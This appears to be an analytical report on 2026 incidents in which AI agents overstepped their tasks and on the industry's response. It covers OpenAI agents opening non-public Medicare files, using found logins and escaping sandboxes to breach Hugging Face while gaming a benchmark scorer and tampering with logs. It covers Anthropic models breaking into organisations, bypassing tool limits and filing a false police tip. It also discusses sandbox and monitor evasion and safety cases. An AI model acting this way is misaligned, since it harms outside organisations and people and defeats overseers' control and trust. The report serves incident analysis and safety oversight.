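|---|---|---|
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
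| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before it wrote to the agency. Its email reported a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for tips from the public, an inbox that was next checked a day and a half later. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

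Nobody noticed the Medicare breach when it happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed it. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

Marles also said that OpenAI's visits to three other Australian sites, including the institute's, appeared "entirely normal". That was probably too generous. Besides the failed attempt on 18 June, Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* describes a second visit to the institute on 20 and 21 June, citing Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab. Transluce found that agents looking for data on medicines ran into the site's anti-bot measures and downloaded a file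 from a pre-production server instead. The file was public, but these agents too had bypassed measures meant to keep bots out. Transluce links them to OpenAI only by their similarity to a known group.

### US government sites: confirmed and alleged

In August, former US officials warned that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems without anyone intending it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer.

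OpenAI confirmed two incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. In one, agents collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and shared it on an online forum, which went beyond their instructions. In the other, an agent used login details it found online to get data from the Census Bureau that was already public. OpenAI said neither incident was a breach, and the SEC and the Census Bureau's parent department found no access to private information.

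The agent used somebody else's login, which its user probably wouldn't have approved. The harm was small because the data behind the login was public, but the agent may not have known that in advance.

The Education Department case is less certain. Transluce reports that agents sent more than 200,000 requests to the department's website on 17 June, including one basic hacking attempt, which failed. When OpenAI made its disclosure, it was still investigating the case and had not confirmed the attempt.

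Press accounts also differ on where OpenAI agents found credentials. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents found developer keys, a kind of password for programs, in the Education Department incident. Hindustan Times mentions found credentials only in connection with the Census Bureau. The two accounts may describe the same event or separate ones.

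Transluce's *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of two public web services that agents had used to fetch pages. The records include the requests but not the instructions that led to them. The lab does "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026), though the tactics match activity that researchers had earlier traced to the company.

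The records show the agents looking for data that seems to match a question about school counsellors and race-related bullying in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark for research agents. If so, somebody was probably training or testing these agents on the kind of questions used to train deep research.

Cable and colleagues found a similar failed attempt against Library and Archives Canada, and milder probing of sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and five states. Agents that couldn't retrieve a photograph from the University of New Mexico's digital library had probed it for weaknesses in seven ways. Cable and colleagues found no agent in the records that had obtained non-public information.

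### Read-only agents that found a way to write

OpenAI's deep research team had started with browsing partly because an agent that can only read seemed safer than one that can act. In May, OpenAI agents working on timed web searches were supposed to have read-only access, but they discovered that they could write on DSEWiki, a small German website about programming, and used it as a message board. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that they kept posting after the site's administrator began deleting their pages.

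The administrator had to clean up, but nobody has reported further damage. According to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026), OpenAI kept quiet about the episode for weeks. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that the Nightingale collective, the outside researchers who had found the wiki posts, had soon identified more sites where agents had posted messages or shared data.

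### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. It had put each agent in its own sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access. The agents exploited a flaw in software that the sandboxes shared, reached the internet, and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

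Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, which produced the time horizons, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of these agents, or nearly 60%, joined the attack.

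OpenAI first said the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions. The investigators concluded that the agents spent most of their effort trying to understand how the scorer worked. The two accounts are compatible, because Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, writes that the agents had a cheat for every ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept such cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs.

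A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the intrusion said the agent he tracked "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported in July. The intrusion still wasn't harmless, because Hugging Face had to contain an attack on systems its customers rely on, and it reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it.

Hugging Face, not OpenAI, caught the attack. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and published a warning on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

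OpenAI could have acted earlier. It reports that its agents were already using the shared software to message one another in May, and that they compromised it and caused an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several such warning signs and failed to act on them.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that the investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and that the company asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. The investigators therefore checked the numbers for that week independently, but the account of how the behaviour began in May comes from OpenAI alone.

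### Anthropic's three organisations

The Hugging Face case led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began reading transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July, by which time it had reached only two of the three.

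The models were playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which the player must find a piece of secret text called the flag. PBS reports that Anthropic gave them a fictional scenario and told them the flag was on another machine. Because of a mistake in the setup, the models had access to the open internet. They looked for the flag on real machines, which they broke into with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

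The earliest incident was in April, so Anthropic took at least 85 days to discover it. The evidence was in Anthropic's own transcripts all that time, and the company found it in one day once it looked.

### The British institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July, while Anthropic was notifying the organisations whose systems its models had entered. AISI had run a hacking evaluation 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs (8%), agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions on the live internet, some against real people. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

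Agents sent malicious files to real people, planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools, and left behind accounts that later agents could use, according to Scientific American. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get the maintainer of a software project to accept its code. The maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI called the attempt its clearest example of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

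The 8% is an average over models that behaved very differently. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unapproved actions, in nine of the 10 runs where they occurred. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, and the remaining five models took none. If AISI had run all seven models equally often, each would have had about 17 runs, and Mythos 5 would have taken unapproved actions in roughly half of its runs.

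### The cases side by side

| Case | Task | Unapproved action | Known harm | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 18 June | Research medical spending | Opened non-public files | No sign of access to patient records | OpenAI, within 55 days |
| SEC, summer | Gather information | Posted public data on a forum | None found | OpenAI, in a later review |
| Census Bureau, summer | Gather information | Used login details found online | None found | OpenAI, in a later review |
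| Education Department, 17 June (alleged) | Probably a benchmark question | Failed hacking attempt | None found | Transluce, which told the department after 100 days |
| Hugging Face, July | Pass a cybersecurity test | Broke into live systems | Intrusion that the company had to contain | Hugging Face, by 13 July |
| Three organisations, from April | Find a hidden text in a fictional network | Broke into real networks | Three compromised organisations | Anthropic, on 24 July |
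| AISI's tests, 25 to 28 July | Solve a hacking challenge | 19 actions on the live internet | None found | AISI, which contained them an hour after discovery |

Some of the worst intrusions came from security tests, as one would expect when developers ask agents to hack. Agents on research tasks did less damage, but their actions are harder to explain because nothing in the tasks called for hacking. Those actions also took longer to come to light than AISI's incident or the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents mostly visited government sites because, as a spokeswoman told the press, the models "often turn to them as authoritative sources".

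### Safeguards that developers had switched off

Few of these agents had all the safeguards of a public product. The Medicare agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI writes that the models in the Hugging Face case ran with reduced safeguards, and that the main one was a research model used only internally. Anthropic had removed the classifiers and monitoring that normally guard against misuse, though its models kept their safety training. AISI had disabled the classifiers that stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping with cyberattacks.

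Testers do this because a classifier that blocks every hacking attempt would prevent them from measuring how well the model can hack. But this makes AISI's 8% a poor guide to how often a shopping agent would attack a website. The shopping agent has a different task, and a separate check may stop it. In Anthropic's browser tests, such checks stopped nearly all attacks.

That is only partly reassuring, because the browser tests involved hostile pages, not an agent that oversteps on its own initiative. Anthropic's check for Claude Code sometimes missed that kind of overstepping. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations despite their safety training, so users of ordinary products need protections beyond the model's own restraint.

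### Misconfiguration, persistence and monitoring

bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its breaches to a "configuration error". A correct setup would have prevented all three, but the setup determines only what an agent can reach. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and the Medicare agent needed it for its research. OpenAI had tried to seal off its cybersecurity agents, but they escaped.

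Persistence towards a score fits more of the cases. Training that scores only results gives full credit to a shortcut, as with the leaked answer in the deep research example. If a website blocks access to a figure and one agent breaks in to find it, that attempt earns full credit, while attempts that honestly report failure score lower. Training on such tasks would make agents less willing to give up, unless the developers also penalised the break-in.

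The Hugging Face agents' interest in the scorer looks like this kind of persistence, and so does the long-running model's hour of attempts to reach GitHub. Albanese said that the Medicare agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". But nobody has traced any of these incidents to particular training tasks. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such cases and investigate the worst ones to find the "motives" behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would do this or review the results.

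Anthropic's cases may also have come from a mistake about what was real rather than from persistence. A model that believes it is inside a fictional network, and that the flag is on another machine, may take a real company's server for part of the game. In a passage from its technical paper that Willison quotes, AISI was similarly unsure how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real people. A clearer boundary around the test would help an agent with this problem more than a different attitude to scores would.

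Weak monitoring let small problems become large ones, although it can't make an agent break into anything. OpenAI had two months between the first unapproved messages and the attack on Hugging Face. The case for blaming monitoring is strongest here, because someone who understood the messages in May could have closed the channel before agents used the same software to escape. OpenAI now calls the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

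Better record-keeping alone would not have prevented the breach. The Medicare agent finished in about an hour, so a review the next morning would only have shortened the delay. Preventing the breach would have required a monitor that pauses the agent while it is working, like the one OpenAI later built for its long-running model. Reviewers also can't assume that the records are genuine. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed (falsified).

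### What OpenAI changed

On 18 August, OpenAI announced it had paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the Hugging Face incident and published a 37-page technical report. It also said it had taken measures to keep agents from organising complex cyberattacks on their own. In September, it introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such incidents, and shared six more reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

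OpenAI has sent notices to more than 100 organisations, but a notice doesn't necessarily mean a break-in. The city of Chicago, for example, learned that OpenAI's technology had obtained public information from a municipal website. There was no sign that it had reached anything sensitive.

Altman conceded that OpenAI had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked, and said it was dealing with the most severe ones first. That order is reasonable with so many cases to sort, but it doesn't fully explain the Medicare delay. OpenAI had already recorded that an agent had opened non-public files on a government server, and it could have sent a short warning to the right official before finishing the rest of the review.

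The August pause was not the last. After a further incident on 20 September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

### The official inquiries

The Australian government has gone furthest. It commissioned a rapid review in September, and on 10 November it released and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It has not released the findings behind them, so outsiders still can't check OpenAI's account of the breach against the government's.

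A recommendation to the Australian government asks it to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so a company in OpenAI's position is under no new duty yet. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* makes a stronger claim, that AI companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. The government also plans a dedicated AI regulator that could impose significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and wants to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

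Officials are also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent serious misconduct by their models. According to HeadTopics, companies that report an incident in time could get some protection from penalties. That seems sensible, because a company that expects punishment has less reason to search its own records, which is how OpenAI found the Medicare breach.

OpenAI will probably face no consequences in Australia. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The police have therefore not confirmed HeadTopics's claim that the agent broke no current law.

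US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach. President Donald Trump has shown little interest in new restrictions. Within a day of OpenAI's disclosure about the federal websites, he told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

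## October 2026: training and testing without the live internet

After finding that its models had broken into three organisations, Anthropic extended the search of its records to ordinary web tasks. On 28 September 2026, it discovered that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. On 9 October, Anthropic announced that it had cut all its internal evaluations off from the live internet. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it would train its frontier models offline. These decisions protect other people's websites while a model is in development, but the finished products still browse them.

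### Claude on real websites

The review began in July with cybersecurity evaluations, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. Anthropic later extended it to search tests on real websites, employees' use of Claude, and training environments with internet access. Anthropic runs each evaluation hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour, and on the live web those rare mistakes also affect real people.

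In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company describes four kinds of unintended action:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- reaching data that required an access token or a fee;
- getting around limits in Anthropic's own tool for fetching web pages.

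Claude Mythos Preview was working on a scientific analysis when a university's public tool for such calculations returned an error. The model found a flaw in the site's software and used it to run the calculation on the university's server, taking a level of control that the university had not offered the public.

Both data cases involved public records. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes one in which Mythos 5 had to work out where a photograph was taken. It could click through web pages only to a limited extent, so it took the data for a local government's property map directly from the server. In the other case, an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for work, and the model queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.

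Several models also got around a limit on the length of web addresses. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that Anthropic had set this limit partly to block injection attacks. No attacker was involved, but once an agent removes such a limit for convenience, the limit no longer stops anyone who later plants hostile instructions on a page.

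The form cases most resemble what ordinary users ask of a web agent. Anthropic gave an unreleased research model a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to open, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real government website and submitted the real form. It did this several times in the same evaluation. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website, and that nobody processed them. These may be the same submissions, but Anthropic does not name the agencies.

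In another evaluation, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in a form but stop before the final submission. The model submitted it several times because it predicted that one more confirmation page would follow. Many products rely on the agent to pause before an irreversible step, and an agent can't do that if it can't identify the last step.

### The homicide tip

The Philadelphia case also involved Haiku 4.5, which was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

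Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and sharing personal information, but did not mention submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says this view may change. The message asked the police to get in touch, but the model had left the name and contact fields blank, which is much easier to explain as filler text than as deception. If the message had reached the police, they would still have had to treat it as a possible lead.

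The tip didn't reach the investigators because the department's system marked it as spam. The model sent it on 18 July, and Anthropic took 72 days to find it. Anthropic told the police on 8 October, after another ten days of technical checks. The department called the delay "unacceptable" and objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from a witness.

Anthropic says all the cases it has found in these four categories had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. That seems fair for the known cases. But the impact was limited partly by a spam filter that happened to work, which was not one of Anthropic's safeguards. Mint also reports that an AI expert cited by Reuters suspects leading companies have had other incidents that nobody has detected or disclosed.

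Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. The Trump administration responded the same day. According to The Insider, it required AI companies to notify anyone affected by such incidents and to fix the problems. Khaama Press' *Anthropic Reports AI Misbehavior on US Government Websites* describes the response as only a call for better safeguards and prompt reporting.

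### How far persistence explains the cases

Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to persistence, meaning Claude looks for a way around an obstacle when it can't finish the task as given. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) connects the behaviour to reward hacking and reports that Anthropic is revising its training environments so they don't reward workarounds. The company also warns that a model's own account of its actions doesn't reliably reveal its motives.

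Persistence fits the incidents with the university server, the paid data and the practice form that wouldn't open, because in each one the intended route failed and the model found another. It fits Haiku 4.5's mistakes much less well. In one, the model misunderstood the website and expected another confirmation page, and in the other it wrote to the police without having met any obstacle. Better rewards should make a model more willing to report failure, but they won't necessarily teach it which button is final or that a police form is the wrong place for sample text.

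Cutting off live access protects against all of these causes, because a mistaken submission can't reach a real site. Anthropic had taken a narrower step in August, when it made offline testing the default for cybersecurity evaluations (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The October decision covers every internal evaluation until the company is satisfied that its safeguards work. Anthropic has moved some tests offline and rebuilt others so that they don't interact with real sites.

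It also tightened its web tools and added automatic detection. When it tested these safeguards on the reported episodes, they blocked every one. This tested only known failures, as did the replays OpenAI ran for its long-running model. A ban on live access in evaluations would not have prevented the case of the state agency's database, which arose from a researcher's everyday use of Claude.

### The escape of 20 September

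OpenAI had already tightened its research systems after the Hugging Face breach. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a new monitoring system for training and testing. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which read the agent's actions, any available reasoning, and the full sequence of events.

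OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If an agent seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. This is a good rule because staff pause the activity if they are still unsure. But the two periods add up to an hour, which is about how long the agent took to get into Australia's Medicare portal. Monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

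On 20 September, an agent got out of an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal off from the internet. It took advantage of a configuration error and reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI paused its frontier training and resumed it on 1 October. (Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the incident to 2 September, but OpenAI's own statement gives the 20th.)

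According to that statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI had already removed live access from frontier training and built an offline copy of the web, and the agent found a way outside it. The company had therefore made the main decision, to remove live access, before the incident, and the pause was to repair the barrier that had failed. A chatbot is an obvious place for an agent to look for help because it can supply an answer that the agent was meant to work out itself.

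### What agents can learn from a stored web

OpenAI calls its replacement for the live internet an "offline world" in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, posted on 23 October. It consists of a large collection of web pages, indexed and stored so that agents can search and open them. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents also get browsers, computer-use tools and places to run code, none of them connected to the live internet. OpenAI says agents can still learn to browse, search and use applications there.

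For the deep research training question about a conference paper, an agent working offline could use the index to find the lists of papers and the authors' employers, if those pages are in the store. It can still choose bad queries or trust the wrong page, and learn to go back.

A stored web has some advantages for training. In the earlier example of eight attempts at one question, each attempt's credit depended on the group's average score. If a website changes between the third and fourth attempts, some of the difference in scores comes from the website. With stored pages, all eight attempts use the same material. Developers can also delete a page that lists the answers, at least once they've found it. And an agent can't edit Wikipedia and then quote its own edit, as WebGPT's researchers had feared.

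Reproducing what happens after a click is harder. OpenAI is also using simulated web environments, according to the Greek site InfoCom. Simulated sites can do more than stored pages, but neither includes everything an agent encounters on the live web.

| On the live web | On a stored page | On a simulated site |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and stock change | The agent sees them as they were on the day of copying | They change in ways that the developers programmed |
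| An order costs money | Nothing happens | Software records a pretend order |
| Other people answer, complain or delete things | The agent can read old comments | Programs or other models play the people |

The developers of a simulated travel site can program a pop-up to move or the last room to sell out while the agent compares prices, but only if they think of these events. People are harder to simulate. During the summer, a software maintainer rejected an agent's code, and a wiki administrator deleted posts by other agents, which kept posting. Developers would want to train agents to stop posting when this happens, but that requires simulating an annoyed stranger well enough for the training to carry over to real people.

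A stored web will also have gaps, and some links may lead to pages that exist on the live web but that nobody saved. Anthropic's research model submitted a real government form when its practice copy wouldn't load. An incomplete offline web could create many more situations like this, each giving a persistent agent a reason to look for a workaround. Developers could reward agents for honestly reporting missing pages. If they reward only correct answers, going offline protects outsiders from the agent's shortcuts but doesn't make the agent less inclined to take them.

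### What a safety case has to show

On 28 September, while its training was paused, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a comprehensive argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

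OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for an aircraft, because each advance in capability adds complexity. Engineers can test a wing under known loads, but a sandbox test depends on how well the model inside can escape, and training is meant to make the model better at solving problems, which could include escaping.

For an offline training run, the central claim would be that no agent can reach a real system without staff noticing in time to stop it. A simple version of the argument multiplies three probabilities for each run:

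P(unnoticed escape) = P(tries) × P(gets out | tries) × P(monitor misses it | tries and gets out)

Suppose an agent tries to escape in one run in 10,000, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and the monitor misses one successful escape in ten. That makes one unnoticed escape per 100 million runs. OpenAI reviewed billions of agent runs after July, and at this rate each billion would include ten unnoticed escapes.

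The last factor is also easy to underestimate. An agent skilled enough to escape a sandbox is probably better than average at avoiding notice. If the monitor misses half of the successful escapes instead of a tenth, a billion runs include 50 undetected escapes instead of 10. A company therefore has to test whether a capable agent can defeat the sandbox and the monitor together, instead of testing each separately and multiplying the results.

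OpenAI tried something close to this when it had teams of agents, running on its models with the strongest hacking skills, look for weaknesses in its research systems. It reports that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors. Harder routes may still exist, and the agents did find previously unknown software flaws, ways out of the virtual machines that separate a task from the underlying computer, and a hidden way for isolated agents to exchange messages.

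Being "offline" is also a matter of degree. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and its testing agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since fixed flaws, tightened network restrictions and reported its findings to the vendors. It has also reserved computing power to run such tests continuously and made them part of the safety cases used to decide whether training can proceed. These tests are stronger evidence than a list of precautions, but a failed attack by today's model is weak evidence of what next year's model could do.

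### The cost of going offline

OpenAI admits that its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Some of its staff had expected this. In September, an anonymous security engineer at OpenAI wrote on X that training needs access to many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. The engineer complained that nearly every post drew five to ten comments telling the company to just unplug its models, and thought this showed how little the public understood the work. A month later, the company did roughly what the commenters had asked for, but weaknesses in the remaining connections suggest that the engineer was right about how difficult it would be.

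Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stronger objection to Fortune before the announcement. He argued that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams to the data centres, in places such as Iowa. He also doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

Adler's first point applies to complete physical separation, which OpenAI does not describe. OpenAI restricts what its models can reach but has kept some of the services its staff need. This costs less than sending all staff to Iowa, but it leaves connections that someone has to defend.

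His second point, about competition, is harder to answer. When a company stops its agents from reaching other people's servers, outsiders get most of the benefit, while the company bears the delay. A rival that keeps training on live websites may develop better web agents sooner. But a breach also harms the company that causes it. OpenAI had already stopped training twice, notified more than 100 organisations and become the subject of official inquiries. Neither company was acting entirely alone, since Anthropic made its announcement two weeks before OpenAI, although Anthropic's covers evaluations and OpenAI's is mainly about training.

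### Products that still browse

OpenAI's recent models power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use apps for their users. A model that never visits a live website in training will first visit one while doing real work for employees or customers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's development into research, use by employees, and release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. In the research stage, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model to behave. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on controls in the product. It now monitors every internal use that involves tools, and most other uses inside and outside the company.

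The order makes sense because a badly behaved model can do less damage when it has less access. But the plan depends on good behaviour offline predicting good behaviour online. A model could learn that the websites it visits are copies and that its actions on them have no real consequences. That sort of confusion may have caused the break-ins during Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises. In one of those three incidents, an unreleased model stopped attacking when it identified its target as a real organisation. Anthropic found this encouraging, but a model that holds back only when it recognises a real target could still attack one that it mistakes for a copy.

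It would be safer to train models to behave as if every site were real. An offline web can support this if developers penalise an unauthorised submission to a simulated police form as heavily as they would a real one. Such a form would also have exposed Haiku 4.5's mistake without involving the police, so offline tests can catch this kind of failure, but they will miss failures that depend on something the copy leaves out.

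Monitoring, the safeguard meant to carry over from the sandbox to the live web, may not make up for this. If chains of thought keep getting harder to monitor, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra's, monitoring will become less reliable as models become more capable.

### Who decides when to reconnect

In its November post, OpenAI still considered training without live internet access the responsible approach. It had said in October that it would continue this until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget points out that the company didn't explain what those safeguards would be. Anthropic's condition, that it must first be confident in its safeguards, is equally vague.

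This leaves the decision to companies that would gain from reconnecting. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review its judgements about each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but both are part of OpenAI's own organisation. Outside checks have already been useful. According to Singh, METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October, the day before OpenAI's announcement, that they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems. If OpenAI published its conditions for restoring access, evaluators like these could test whether it had met them before its agents returned to other people's websites.
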